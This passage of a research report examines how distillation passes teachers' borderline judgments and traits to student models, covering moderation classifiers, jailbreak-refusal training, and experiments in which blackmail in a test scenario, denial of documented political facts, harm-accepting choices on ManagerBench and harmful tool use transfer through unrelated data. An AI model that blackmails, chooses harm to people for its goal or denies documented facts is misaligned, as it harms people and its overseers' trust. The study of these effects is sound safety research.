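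where $\rho(0)$ is the density of decisions with a margin close to zero and $\mathbb{E}|\Delta g|$ is the average size of the change in margin. The half is there because only changes towards the boundary can flip a decision. In Felicio's data, compression pushed close decisions towards the boundary almost exactly half the time. A student with a misplaced threshold, like the one that never saw a 3, would push them mostly one way.

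*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) tested how well the original model's margin predicts which decisions flip after compression. In random pairs of one flipped and one unflipped item, the flipped item had the smaller margin 72 to 99% of the time, depending on the compression method. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) found that the margin predicted flips in image classifiers when compression preserved accuracy and changed 2.4 to 4.1% of decisions, but methods that damaged accuracy also flipped confident decisions. Distilled students that disagree with their teachers on 14% or more of items may be too different for the teacher's margin to predict much.

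### What happens to a teacher's doubts

Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) tested this directly on distilled students in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*. For each item, they took the teacher's most probable label and plotted the teacher's log odds for it against the student's. If a student matched its teacher exactly, every point would lie on the diagonal. They made these plots for 18 combinations of teacher, student and image dataset, and for 12 with text, in which versions of the language model RoBERTa sorted news stories, judged film reviews or compared pairs of sentences.

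In all 18 image settings, students tended to be even less confident than their teachers on test items where the teacher had low confidence. In some settings, they were also more confident than the teacher where its confidence was high. Nagarajan and colleagues call this exaggeration, but it differs from sharpening when there are only two possible verdicts. For example, if a teacher had 0.60 confidence in its preferred verdict, a student with lower confidence in that verdict would be closer to undecided or would favor the other one.

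The pattern was different for text, which is the closer comparison with language models. On items where the teacher was unsure, some students' probabilities were well above the teacher's and others well below. On items where the teacher was confident, students stayed closer to it and were, if anything, more confident. This pattern was clear in four of the text settings, weaker in four and absent in the other four, all of which paired models of different sizes. A 60 to 40 judgment might become 80 to 20 on one request and 45 to 55 on a similar one, even though the student trained on the teacher's full probabilities and so lost no information through sampling.

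Their explanation starts from the fact that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, learns strong patterns in the data quickly and weak ones slowly. In linear regression, the share of a pattern learned by time $t$ is $1-e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ measures the pattern's strength. Suppose the teacher stops after learning 95% of a strong pattern and 45% of a weak one. A student that trains for the same time on the teacher's outputs learns those same shares of what the teacher learned, so it ends up with about 90% of the strong pattern and 20% of the weak one.

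Nagarajan and colleagues proved this effect for linear regression and found it in small image networks. To link it to confidence, they gave 20% of the CIFAR-100 training images wrong labels, which a network can fit only through weak patterns. The teacher had low confidence in these labels, and the student had even less. In this case the further drop was useful, and the student became more accurate than its teacher.

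Edge cases may depend on the weak patterns. Many training examples would teach a student that requests mentioning exploits are risky, but far fewer would teach it that a proof of concept that only crashes PHP differs from an attack that takes over the server. If the explanation carries over to language models, the student would lose more of the second lesson than the first, and its verdict would depend more on the kind of request and less on the details that made the teacher hesitate.

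### Inherited and removed mistakes

The jet-tagging study, *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, gives a more favourable picture of copying. It trained five kinds of student on each of six teachers to distinguish jets (sprays of particles) from top quarks from background jets, which come from lighter particles. Each model's threshold was the score at which it accepted half of the real top-quark jets. The table shows how many background jets one kind of student, a plain transformer, wrongly accepted with and without training on the strongest teacher.

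| Background jets the student accepts | Without a teacher | With the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher accepts them too | 211 | 235 |
| Teacher rejects them | 303 | 100 |
| **Total** | **514** | **335** |

In one teacher-student pair, distillation added 24 of the teacher's mistakes and removed 203 others. The student made fewer mistakes, but the share that its teacher also made rose from 41% to 70%. Across the 30 pairs, distillation added between 6 and 67 of the teacher's mistakes and removed between 74 and 203 others. When two teachers disagreed about a background jet, a student was more likely to accept the jet if its own teacher did.

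True labels carried 30% of the weight in the students' training, and the teacher's soft labels carried the other 70%. The final version of each student was the one that best fit the true labels on separate validation data. The true labels pulled students away from their teacher's mistakes, but a student learning edge-case judgments would not have such labels.

The study also allows a check of the boundary argument, because it split the jets in each class into ten equal groups by the probability the teacher gave the true class. In the groups where that probability was highest, students agreed with the teacher even without distillation. In the others, distillation moved the student's average probability towards the teacher's. In the lowest group of top-quark jets, the teacher mistook about half for background. Students trained without a teacher did better than the teacher on this group, and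 distillation moved students towards the teacher's mistakes.

A teacher therefore has the most influence on the cases that are hard for it, because on easy cases the student would reach the same verdict anyway. But this doesn't show that students copy hard cases precisely. Each group holds about 20,000 jets, and an average over that many can match the teacher's average even if individual verdicts differ from the teacher's in both directions, as they did in the RoBERTa experiments. The least confident group also mixes jets on which the teacher was uncertain with jets it got confidently wrong, and the boundary argument predicts larger errors only for the uncertain ones.

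Average divergence is similarly hard to convert into a number of flipped verdicts. Distillation more than halved the average KL divergence between teacher and student, but Felicio found that flips grow roughly with the square root of KL divergence. If the same relation held for distilled students, halving the divergence would prevent only about 30% of flips.

Copying also fails if the student is too small. Distillation did not bring the probabilities of a transformer with about 1,000 parameters any closer to the teacher's. A student with a different design and about 2,000 parameters moved a little closer, and transformers with 16,000 or more moved much closer. Language models have billions of parameters, so this limit matters mainly as a warning that a student may have enough capacity to learn a teacher's clear verdicts but not the finer distinctions behind its doubtful ones.

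### Measurements on language models

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled larger teachers into language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using three methods and 19 tasks. Distillation improved the smallest models' average performance by up to 10%, but it didn't reliably increase agreement with the teacher. In mathematics, the students that agreed most with their teachers weren't significantly better than the rest. Students that reached correct answers didn't necessarily reproduce the teacher's reasoning, but the paper measured this by overlapping word sequences, which would miss the same reasoning in different words.

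*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) measured agreement more finely, using tiny language models that predict the next character of Shakespeare's text. Distilled students agreed with their teacher more than students trained without one did, and a disproportionate share of the extra agreement was on predictions the teacher got wrong. This may bear on edge cases, because several next characters are often plausible. A "wrong" prediction is often just a reasonable guess that differs from Shakespeare's text, and a student that repeats it is copying the teacher's choice among plausible options.

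Other studies measure fidelity by the probability the teacher assigns to the student's text. *ResOPD* (2026) reports the average negative log probability of the student's tokens under the teacher, where lower values count as closer copying. Its new distillation method lowered this from 0.46 to 0.36, while an older method levelled off near 0.385. However, this measure favours sharpening, as comparing single answers does. If a teacher helps 60% of the time, an exact copy scores 0.67 on the choice of whether to help, while a student that always helps gets a better score of 0.51.

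*Hesitation-Aware On-Policy Distillation for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined where teacher and student differ before distillation. Diffusion language models fill in many masked positions of a text at once and can postpone the uncertain ones. The student's decoder hesitated at fewer than a quarter of positions, but these accounted for 66.1% of the divergence from the teacher. This fits the boundary argument, at least for choices between tokens, though many of those choices affect only wording.

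Whether a student can copy a teacher's uncertainty also depends on how the data records it. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained models to state how confident they were in their answers to trivia questions. One set of training labels came from how often an answer appeared across repeated samples, and another from a probe, a small classifier that reads confidence from the model's internal activity. On the fifth of questions where the two differed most, students trained on answer frequencies missed their own labels by 0.415 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but missed the probe's values, which they were not trained on, by only 0.126. The study attributes this to noise in the frequencies, which matters for edge cases because a student would have to copy how often the teacher gives each verdict.

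### Uncertainty that no label resolves

Classifier experiments show how students copy a teacher's uncertainty about facts, such as which number the writer of a smudged digit meant. No such fact settles whether a borderline security request is "harmful", so these experiments can't show whether a student copies only how often the teacher reaches each verdict on such value terms, or also how it weighs the considerations behind the verdict.

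A classifier's fixed labels, such as "3" and "not 3", also leave out much of what a language model does. A language model can explain a flaw without demonstrating it, or write the proof of concept with a warning. To compare a student with its teacher, someone has to decide which of these answers count as the same verdict. Cui and Pei point out that most measurements of fidelity in language models cover only the next token.

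The difference matters most when a developer tries to repair an uncertain judgment. *Cognitive-Uncertainty Guided Knowledge Distillation for Accurate Classification of Student Misconceptions* (2026) describes a model that sorts schoolchildren's explanations of their mathematics answers by the misconception they show. One child wrote that a third of a shape was unshaded "Because its simplified from 3 ninth". The model gave 0.53 to a wrong label and 0.43 to the correct one. The paper's method trains the model more on the true label in such cases, which corrects the boundary between labels. A developer who did the same for a 53 to 43 judgment on a security request would first have to choose the correct verdict, and the student would then learn the developer's judgment instead of the teacher's.

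## What happens when borderline examples are kept in the data or filtered out

A developer who has collected a teacher's answers can keep the borderline ones, delete them, or replace them with answers from another source. Deletion keeps doubtful verdicts out of the student's training data, but it isn't neutral, because users will still send the finished student borderline requests and it will have to respond to them.

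### Moderation models that learn from another model's labels

Moderation models decide whether a request to a chatbot, or the chatbot's answer, is harmful. Some developers train them on a larger model's labels, with the borderline items left in. For *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 87,000 examples to judge whether a request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. OpenAI's GPT-4 assigned all three labels to roughly 36,000 synthetic requests paired with answers, and the team recategorised examples whose labels didn't match what they had intended.

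Rao and colleagues then had people label 500 examples and compared GPT-4's labels with the majority vote. They also built a separate test set of 1,725 requests with answers, which three people labelled independently.

| Judgment | Agreement between people (kappa) | GPT-4 labels matching the human vote | GPT-4's F1 | WildGuard's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the request harmful? | 0.55 | 92% | 87.9 | 88.9 |
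| Is the answer harmful? | 0.50 | 82% | 77.3 | 75.4 |
| Is the answer a refusal? | 0.72 | 95% | 92.4 | 88.6 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 (chance level) to 1 (complete agreement). F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of harmful items a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. People agreed least about harmful answers, and GPT-4 also matched the human majority least often there, so those labels were the most open to dispute.

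The student's scores are close to those of its teacher, GPT-4, but the total for harmful requests combines differences in opposite directions. The student scored higher on adversarial requests, which are designed to get past a model's safeguards (85.5 versus 81.6), and lower on plain requests (91.7 versus 93.4). These scores compare each model with the human majority, so they don't show how often student and teacher gave the same verdict on the same item.

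The test set also leaves out the most disputed items. Three people judged each item and could answer "unsure", and Rao and colleagues removed every item on which no two of them agreed. They kept items with a two-to-one split and counted the majority's verdict as correct.

An early version of the classifier had trouble with answers that fall between help and refusal, mostly helpful answers with warnings or caveats. The team had GPT-4 write over 2,000 more refusals and helpful answers of the kinds the classifier got wrong. For these borderline answers, the classifier depended on GPT-4 for the examples as well as the labels.

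Later moderation models can mark a case as disputed. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes models with a third label, "controversial", which counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. On most test sets, the better of the two modes beat a version trained without the third label. Picking the better mode afterwards gives the three-label model an advantage, but the result fits the report's explanation that test sets follow different safety policies, which a two-label model can't satisfy at once.

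How developers count controversial items can make a large difference to a model's scores. In a multilingual comparison in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard averaged 87.1 in loose mode and 78.9 in strict mode, while the 0.6-billion-parameter version averaged 82.6 and 79.9. The smaller gap could mean that the small model uses the "controversial" label less often, though the scores alone can't confirm this.

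Distillation raised the average F1 of the 4-billion-parameter version by about 0.5 to 1.1 points, depending on the mode and whether the model judged requests or answers. That gain doesn't show whether the student labels the same items controversial as its teacher.

### Training with and without borderline refusals

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared student models trained with and without a teacher's borderline answers. The teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, answered 28,190 jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model to produce something harmful. A separate model then classified 57.2% of the answers as simple refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" answers, which are technically safe but close to harmful ones, often because they discuss a sensitive topic in depth. The remaining 9.7% fit neither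 category.

The team fine-tuned three students on all the answers, then fresh copies on only the simple refusals. The table shows how often each student gave an unsafe answer to 3,150 jailbreak prompts from a different collection.

| Student | Before training | Trained on all answers | Trained on simple refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
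| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Every student gave fewer unsafe answers when it trained only on simple refusals. One example suggests that the boundary answers might do harm because the student learns to discuss a sensitive subject without learning the judgment that keeps the teacher's answer safe. Asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, o1-mini mentioned motorways and employment but said these were inseparable from his genocidal ideology. The trained Gemma model answered in the same measured tone, but listed ideas that had resonated with Germans, including anti-Semitism.

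The experiment can't show that the boundary answers were responsible. Training on simple refusals alone also excluded the 9.7% that fitted neither category, including any answers in which o1-mini had complied with a harmful request. This filtering cut the training data by 43%, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues report no run with the same number of answers removed at random. The "boundary" category is also broad, and covers some answers because of their format, such as lists and mathematics questions.

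Another limit of the test is that it contained only jailbreak prompts, so a student that refused everything would have scored perfectly. A student that saw only blunt refusals may just have learned to refuse more, even on ambiguous questions that its teacher would have answered carefully.

### Swapping answers between two training pipelines

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had good reason to expect that deleting examples would remove unwanted behaviour. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, the team gave pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and compared them with the finished models. The tests included unsafe answers, refusals of harmless requests that look harmful, and cheating on programming tasks. Both versions scored similarly, so later training seemed to add little. The team cautions that this may not hold for other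 companies' models or future versions of Gemini.

The team found that deleting the fine-tuning examples that display a trait often works surprisingly poorly as a way to weaken it, even though it should work if those examples cause the trait. The study of hereditary traits introduced earlier, which the team published in June 2026, investigates why. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) lists both studies under a programme that works with the Gemini teams to change production models.

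Google DeepMind used a judge model to score the three traits. The date confusion score was how often Gemini expressed doubt about the year across 800 prompts to summarise documents dated 2026. The blackmail score was how often Gemini resorted to blackmail in the test scenario, and the negative emotion score was a rating from 0 to 10 of the distress Gemini expressed.

The method requires two training pipelines, one that produces the traits and one that doesn't. The team used Gemini 3 Flash and Olmo 3, an open model. Each pipeline consists of a pretrained model, a set of prompts, and answers to those prompts. The researchers could see which component carried a trait by swapping one at a time.

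The runs described earlier used the same 10,000 prompts, selected at random from Olmo's training data, and differed only in the answers. One run kept the answers Olmo had trained on, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. In three others, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1 wrote new answers. Only date confusion and blackmail clearly depended on which models wrote the answers.

Negative emotion fell when Olmo's prompts replaced Gemini's own, whichever model wrote the answers. Something specific to Gemini's prompt collection may cause the emotion, or the Olmo prompts may contain too little about how a model should respond to repeated criticism. Pretraining also seems to matter, because Olmo showed much less distress than Gemini after training on the same data.

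Olmo's clean record on blackmail also calls for caution. It probably reflects a lack of ability, because Olmo almost never noticed an opportunity to blackmail anyone. This matters less when comparing teachers, because every run used Gemini 3 Flash as the student.

The team also mixed the two sets of answers, randomly choosing either the Gemini answer or the one from Olmo's data for each prompt. Date confusion rose roughly linearly with the share of Gemini answers. The blackmail results were noisier and seemed to approach the all-Gemini result at a lower share. A student trained on answers from two teachers may therefore end up between them on one trait and close to one of them on another.

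### Deleting examples and replacing them

The main experiment mixed the answers by subject. For date confusion, the team selected the 734 prompts (about 7% of the total) where either answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, it selected the 540 prompts (about 5%) where either answer involved role-play. The table shows the results of the four training runs for each trait.

| Answers to the selected prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Trait in the student |
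|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo data | Present |
| Deleted | Olmo data | Absent |
| Olmo data | Gemini's | Absent |
| Deleted | Gemini's | Present |

Gemini's answers to a small set of prompts were enough to produce the trait when everything else came from Olmo's data. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts removed the trait, even though more than 90% of the answers were still Gemini's. However, deleting the prompts from the Gemini data had almost no effect.

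Part of the reason is that replacement is the stronger intervention, as Google DeepMind points out. Deletion only removes examples that push the student towards doubting the date, while replacement also adds examples of another model accepting it. After deletion, the student has no direct instruction about dates, so it learns from related behaviour in the remaining Gemini answers.

The team also tried other subsets. None changed date confusion more than its size would suggest, but almost all changed blackmail. The most striking case involved WildGuardMix, the data that Rao and colleagues built for their moderation model, which also supplied some of Olmo's prompts. The researchers chose 89 of these prompts for which either Gemini's answer or the answer in Olmo's data was a refusal. They used Gemini's answers to these prompts and took all other answers from Olmo's data. Blackmail rose, although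 the 89 answers made up less than 1% of the data.

This result suggests that a model's borderline refusals are hard to edit in isolation, since a handful of answers to sensitive requests can alter behaviour in a situation with no obvious connection to them. The team doesn't know why this happens. For the role-play prompts, it thinks that Gemini readily plays along with fictional scenarios, and that a student which learns this habit treats the blackmail test as another story to act out.

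### Which explanations survive

Google DeepMind began with seven explanations for why deleting examples fails. Swapping the teacher model gave evidence against most of them for two traits, date confusion and blackmail. Both traits changed with the teacher, so neither pretraining nor the choice of prompts can be enough to cause them.

Subliminal learning is also unlikely because, in the form the team considered, it requires the teacher and student to have the same starting weights, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had different ones. Simple copying also doesn't easily explain why the students doubted the date less than their teachers but blackmailed more.

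A more ordinary explanation is that the filter catches only obvious examples. Some answers might treat a recent date with suspicion too slight for the judge to detect, and a student trained on them could learn to openly disbelieve such dates. If so, a more sensitive filter should help.

Another possible explanation is that the student learns what kind of assistant would write all the answers it sees. If an assistant that writes like Gemini would probably doubt the date, the student may start to doubt it without seeing any examples of that doubt. The student might recognise the style as Gemini's and draw on what it read about Gemini in pretraining, or it might infer the character from the answers alone. In either case, deleting more examples of the doubt would do little to prevent it if the remaining answers still suggested the same character.

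The three traits behaved so differently that the team considers a single "Gemini-ness" unlikely. They see the smooth effect of random mixing as mild evidence for some version of the character account, but can't yet rule out that mild examples spread through the data carry the behaviour. This matters for edge cases because a developer could in principle find all the mild examples that teach a borderline verdict, whereas there may be no such set if the student is inferring a character.

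### The same experiment with open models

An independent researcher repeated parts of the study with open models and published the results in an informal post. The researcher used 20,000 prompts from Olmo's training data. Each teacher came from a different model family than its student, so subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation here too.

In the blackmail test, the teacher was Google's Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed in almost every run. The student, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, blackmailed in 4.7% of runs before training and about 26% afterwards. The researcher then deleted or replaced the answers to 844 role-play prompts, which made up 4.2% of the data.

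| Training data | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None (student before training) | 4.7% |
| All of Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
| Role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Role-play answers replaced with Qwen's | 8.7% |

Replacing 4.2% of the answers removed about four fifths of the increase in blackmail, while deleting the same answers removed none of it. Even after the replacement, the student blackmailed more often than Qwen3.5-9B, which supplied the new answers and blackmailed in 2% of runs. The transfer also depended on which model was the student. The pretrained version of Qwen3.5-9B blackmailed in at most 1% of runs after the researcher trained it on Gemma's answers.

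The pretrained Qwen3.5-9B showed more distress after training on answers from Gemma 3 27B than after training on answers from a Llama model. This result for negative emotion differs from Google DeepMind's, where the identity of the teacher hardly mattered. Whether a trait passes from teacher to student may therefore depend on the pair of models as much as on the trait.

The researcher also tested whether more thorough filtering would help. A judge model flagged 1,011 of the 20,000 examples as containing any trace of negative emotion. Running the judge three times and deleting everything flagged in any pass removed 1,988. The student's distress, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 0.68 after the first filter and 0.63 after the second, a difference within the normal variation between runs. Of the additional examples, 93% scored no higher than 2 out of 10 in any pass, so most were borderline cases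 for the filter. Deleting them made no clear difference, which is some evidence against the idea that the trait survives through mild examples that a single pass misses.

The researcher also tested the idea that the student recognises its teacher, by deleting every answer that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names and retraining the student. The student no longer identified itself as Gemma, but its answers showed just as much distress.

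Date confusion has been harder to reproduce. A reader who commented on Google DeepMind's post tested three open models and found that the two Gemma models doubted the date, though not much more than Qwen did. The independent researcher found no doubts in 64 answers from Gemini 3 Flash, a model in which Google DeepMind had reported the trait. This version of the test was therefore probably too weak to detect it.

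### Inherited censorship

The independent researcher's experiment on political censorship comes closer to testing a judgment about what a model should say. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, often refuses to answer or repeats the Chinese government's account when asked about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre or the treatment of Uyghurs. On 90 such questions, it actively denied about 44% of the documented facts. The student, the pretrained version of Llama 3.2 3B, denied about 1%.

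A filter searched the 20,000 training examples for topics sensitive to the Chinese government and found only four. After training on the rest, the student denied about 35% of the facts. A pretrained model is a weak baseline because it hasn't yet learned to answer questions reliably, so part of the increase over that baseline could come from a small model confidently getting things wrong. That wouldn't explain why the student's errors took the form of denials.

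As a better control, the researcher then wrote 660 new prompts about China, paired them with answers from either Qwen or Gemma 3 27B (which is more honest on these subjects), and added them to the original 20,000. The student denied 48% of the facts when trained with Qwen's answers and about 5% with Gemma's. The new prompts were the same in both runs and made up only about 3% of the data, so the difference must come from the answers.

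The tested facts are well documented, so these questions aren't edge cases in the full sense. But developers have made different decisions about whether to discuss those facts, and a student can evidently learn one developer's policy from data that almost never mentions the subject. Early follow-up work suggests that answers about politics in general, which the filter left in place, may be part of the cause.

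### When deletion does work

Deletion sometimes works. Another group, also reporting informally, mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary ones. A model trained on the mixture gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. Deleting 6,000 examples at random reduced this to 13.9%. Deleting examples selected by a judge model removed 97% of the risky advice, and the harmful answers disappeared.

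The same group then tried to remove everyday habits from Olmo 3, such as telling upset users that their feelings are valid. They scored about 25,000 fine-tuning examples for how much each seemed to encourage a habit, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained again. For most habits, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Training only on programming problems also brought out most of the same habits. The group's best guess is that the model had already learned the habits in earlier training and that fine-tuning only brings them out.

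Refusal was the main exception. Deleting the relevant examples weakened it, and adding the examples most associated with refusal to a dataset of programming problems brought it back. This model seems to have learned to refuse during fine-tuning, which would explain why deleting the relevant examples had an effect.

This exception matters because refusal is the trait most relevant to borderline requests. A developer can apparently change how often a student refuses by deleting refusals from the training data. But the experiment measured only the student's general tendency to refuse, not whether it still drew the line where its teacher did.

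### How an omitted case gets its verdict

A simple model can reconcile these results. Suppose a student decides a request by averaging the teacher's verdicts on its training examples, with more weight on similar ones. For the proof-of-concept request, there are $n$ examples of nearly identical requests, each with a weight of 1, and $m$ related requests, each with a smaller weight $w$. If the training answers help with a share $p$ of the first group and $q$ of the second, the student helps with probability

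$$\frac{np+wmq}{n+wm}.$$

Suppose a dataset has 50 nearly identical borderline requests, 60% of which the teacher helps with, and 950 related requests with a weight of 0.02 each. The table shows how often the student helps when the developer keeps the 50 borderline examples, deletes them, or replaces their answers with those of a stricter model that helps 10% of the time. All the figures are invented.

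| Treatment of the borderline examples | Teacher helps with 80% of related requests | With 60% | With 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 66% | 60% | 49% |
| Deleted | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| Answers replaced | 29% | 24% | 13% |

The middle column resembles the Gemini result. When the teacher behaves the same way on related requests, deleting the borderline examples changes nothing, because the student learns the same judgment from the remaining answers. Replacing the borderline examples has a large effect, because the new answers contradict the remaining ones.

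The outer columns resemble the study of boundary refusals. The answers left in that study were blunt refusals, unlike the careful answers the team had deleted, so the deletion changed the students' behaviour. The same reasoning applies to refusal in Olmo 3, since the remaining programming problems contained few refusals to learn from.

This calculation shows how removing edge cases could make a student's judgment more decisive than its teacher's, or reverse it, although language models don't literally compute such an average and none of these experiments tracked the effect of deleting individual ambiguous requests. If most of the security examples left after filtering are harmless explanations of flaws, a student might help with the proof of concept 80% of the time, where its teacher helped 60%. If most are requests for working attacks, it might help only 20% of the time. Either way, the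 student doesn't keep the teacher's uncertainty, and the developer hasn't chosen the result.

It is also hard to predict which examples are related. Google DeepMind replaced different groups of answers, retrained the model each time, and found that role-play answers mattered most for blackmail. A developer looking for the source would probably have searched for threats and secrets. Someone trying to change a student model's verdict on proofs of concept might have to run the same kind of experiment, and might find that the decisive examples concern fiction or chemistry.

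## Value trade-offs and opinions passed on through unrelated tasks

Training data can change how a student model resolves value conflicts even when the data contains no such conflicts. Some of the most direct evidence comes from Tang and Yen, who trained student models only on correct answers to science and reasoning questions.

### Teachers trained towards opposite choices

The harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers learned from 22 short scenarios, each of which stops at a decision and has two possible endings. One begins "When a change carries a two percent chance of injury, I". The speaker holds the change until the risk is gone in the harm-avoiding ending, and treats two percent as low enough to proceed in the harm-accepting one. Other scenarios are about whether harm matters less when nobody can trace it, or whether a practice is acceptable because it is common in the industry.

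Tang and Yen trained one copy of Qwen3-32B towards each set of endings. During training, they also pushed each copy's internal activity towards the opposite ending, so the model had to learn the intended choice firmly enough to withstand the push. They did the same with Mistral-Small-3.2-24B.

Each model also had a control copy trained on 22 neutral choices, such as whether to put a date before or after a title. A pilot had shown that this control was necessary. One copy in the pilot learned to agree or disagree with personality statements, and another learned from unrelated statements in the same format. When the models answered directly, harm acceptance rose 68% as much in the second copy as in the first, so most of the apparent change in values came from the format. In the final version, the Qwen control copy avoided harm in 48.6% of cases, close to the original model's 50.6%.

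About 7,000 of the 16,364 science and reasoning questions passed the correctness filter for the Qwen teachers. The resulting training data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

The test was ManagerBench, a benchmark in which a model running an operation must choose between its goal and people's safety. In one item, an AI managing a delivery fleet can either keep the current routes at safe speeds or adopt faster routing that halves delivery times but carries a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians.

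Two copies of Granite-4.1-8B, trained on answers from opposite Qwen teachers, gave different answers to this item. The student of the harm-accepting teacher chose the faster routes, on the grounds that injuries would be hard to trace to the AI and that leading organisations already did the same. Both arguments resemble endings from the teacher's 22 scenarios, though they may also have come from the full test item. The student of the harm-avoiding teacher listed much the same drawbacks and benefits but kept the safe routes, giving as its reason that even a 5% chance of injury was a serious ethical concern.

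### How much of the teachers' difference the students kept

The table shows the percentage of ManagerBench's harm questions on which each model avoided harm. The gap is the difference between the harm-avoiding and harm-accepting columns, calculated before rounding. The last column is the gap between each pair of students divided by the gap between their teachers.

| Model | Unaltered teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap | Share of teachers' gap |
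|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-32B teachers themselves** | 50.6 | 24.9 | 56.3 | 31.4 | |
| Student Qwen2.5-7B | 45.6 | 31.0 | 58.7 | 27.7 | 88% |
| Student Granite-4.1-8B | 44.7 | 28.1 | 51.5 | 23.5 | 75% |
| Student Ministral-8B | 25.1 | 18.9 | 34.2 | 15.2 | 48% |
| **Mistral-Small teachers themselves** | 36.8 | 21.2 | 48.0 | 26.8 | |
| Student Qwen2.5-7B | 26.6 | 30.8 | 44.3 | 13.6 | 51% |
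| Student Granite-4.1-8B | 31.0 | 30.3 | 30.7 | 0.3 | 1% |
| Student Ministral-8B | 11.3 | 10.4 | 16.4 | 6.0 | 22% |

The highest percentages are probably overestimates. Tang and Yen retrained two of the students twice on the Qwen teachers' answers, using different random seeds. The gaps were 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 18.6 and 16.7 points for Granite, all smaller than in the same student's first run. Averaged over all three runs, Qwen2.5-7B kept 74% of the teachers' difference and Granite kept 62%.

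The two teachers also shifted by different amounts, which the overall gap doesn't show. The harm-accepting Qwen teacher avoided harm 26 points less often than the original model, while the harm-avoiding teacher did so only 6 points more often. Compared with students of the unaltered teacher, the harm-accepting teacher's students avoided harm 6 to 17 points less often, and the harm-avoiding teacher's students did so 7 to 13 points more often. The students therefore shifted less than the harm-accepting teacher but more than the harm-avoiding one. Some of this could be chance, because Tang and Yen trained the unaltered teacher's students only once.

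Transfer from the Mistral teachers was much weaker and depended on the student. Granite's three versions were almost identical, and Ministral-8B kept less than a quarter of the teachers' difference even though the same company makes Mistral and Ministral. Tang and Yen didn't identify the cause.

A developer who looked only at accuracy would miss the difference in values. Before distillation, Qwen2.5-7B scored 37% on a set of unseen science questions. Its score rose to 58% with the harm-accepting Qwen teacher and 56% with the harm-avoiding one.

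ManagerBench also includes control scenarios in which only property is at risk, so a model that avoids only harm to people should still pursue its goal. Qwen2.5-7B pursued the goal 95% of the time after learning from the harm-accepting Qwen teacher, but 85% after learning from the harm-avoiding one. The teachers pursued it 98% and 87% of the time, respectively. The students may therefore have inherited a general willingness to sacrifice the goal, and not only a judgment about human safety.

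### Refusals and tool choices

Tang and Yen also measured how often the students complied with harmful requests in two collections, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. The students' results didn't consistently follow their teachers' leanings, but the two Qwen teachers hardly differed. The teachers complied with 5.5% and 5.0% of HarmBench requests, and 30.7% and 31.4% of SORRY-Bench requests. The students had almost no difference to inherit, so the result doesn't show that borderline refusals fail to transfer.

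Training on science answers changed how often the students refused requests. Qwen2.5-7B complied with 34% of SORRY-Bench requests before distillation and 41–49% afterwards, depending on the Qwen teacher. Granite's compliance fell from 33% to 22–25%. A student's response to a borderline request can therefore change during distillation without becoming more like the teacher's.

Some transfer appeared on PropensityBench, where an agent can switch to a harmful tool when the permitted one keeps failing. When the harmful tool's name made the harm obvious, Granite trained on the harm-accepting teacher's outputs chose it in 75% of the scenarios where it used any tool, compared with 68% for Granite trained on the harm-avoiding teacher's outputs. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 31% and 26%. This evidence is weaker because Granite's result depends on how the benchmark counts unfinished scenarios, and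 the Qwen2.5-7B students differed greatly in how often they used any tool.

### What carries the leaning

Tang and Yen compared the two Qwen teachers token by token to find where the leaning was in the science answers. They looked for divergence tokens, positions where the teachers would write different next tokens after the same preceding words. Only about 2% of positions were divergence tokens, and many of these were ordinary words, punctuation or formatting marks, so a filter for harmful content would have nothing to catch. The word "how" was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers, but never in the harm-avoiding teacher's.

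Tang and Yen then trained students on the same answers but excluded the divergence tokens from the training signal. Some of the leaning remained in both models, but Granite's gap fell from 23.5 points to 9.5, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 27.7 to 19.6. Excluding the same number of random positions instead gave gaps of 26.1 for Granite and 27.1 for Qwen2.5-7B. The Granite result is more convincing, because one of the repeat runs for Qwen2.5-7B had a gap of only 18.7 without any exclusions.

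Paraphrasing the teachers' answers didn't remove the difference between students either. Before distillation, each of the three student models paraphrased the Qwen teachers' answers, and each student was then trained separately on each model's paraphrases. In all nine combinations of paraphraser and student, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more often than the student of the harm-accepting one. The gap was 26.5 points when Qwen2.5-7B learned from Granite's paraphrases, but only 3.7 when Ministral-8B learned from its own.

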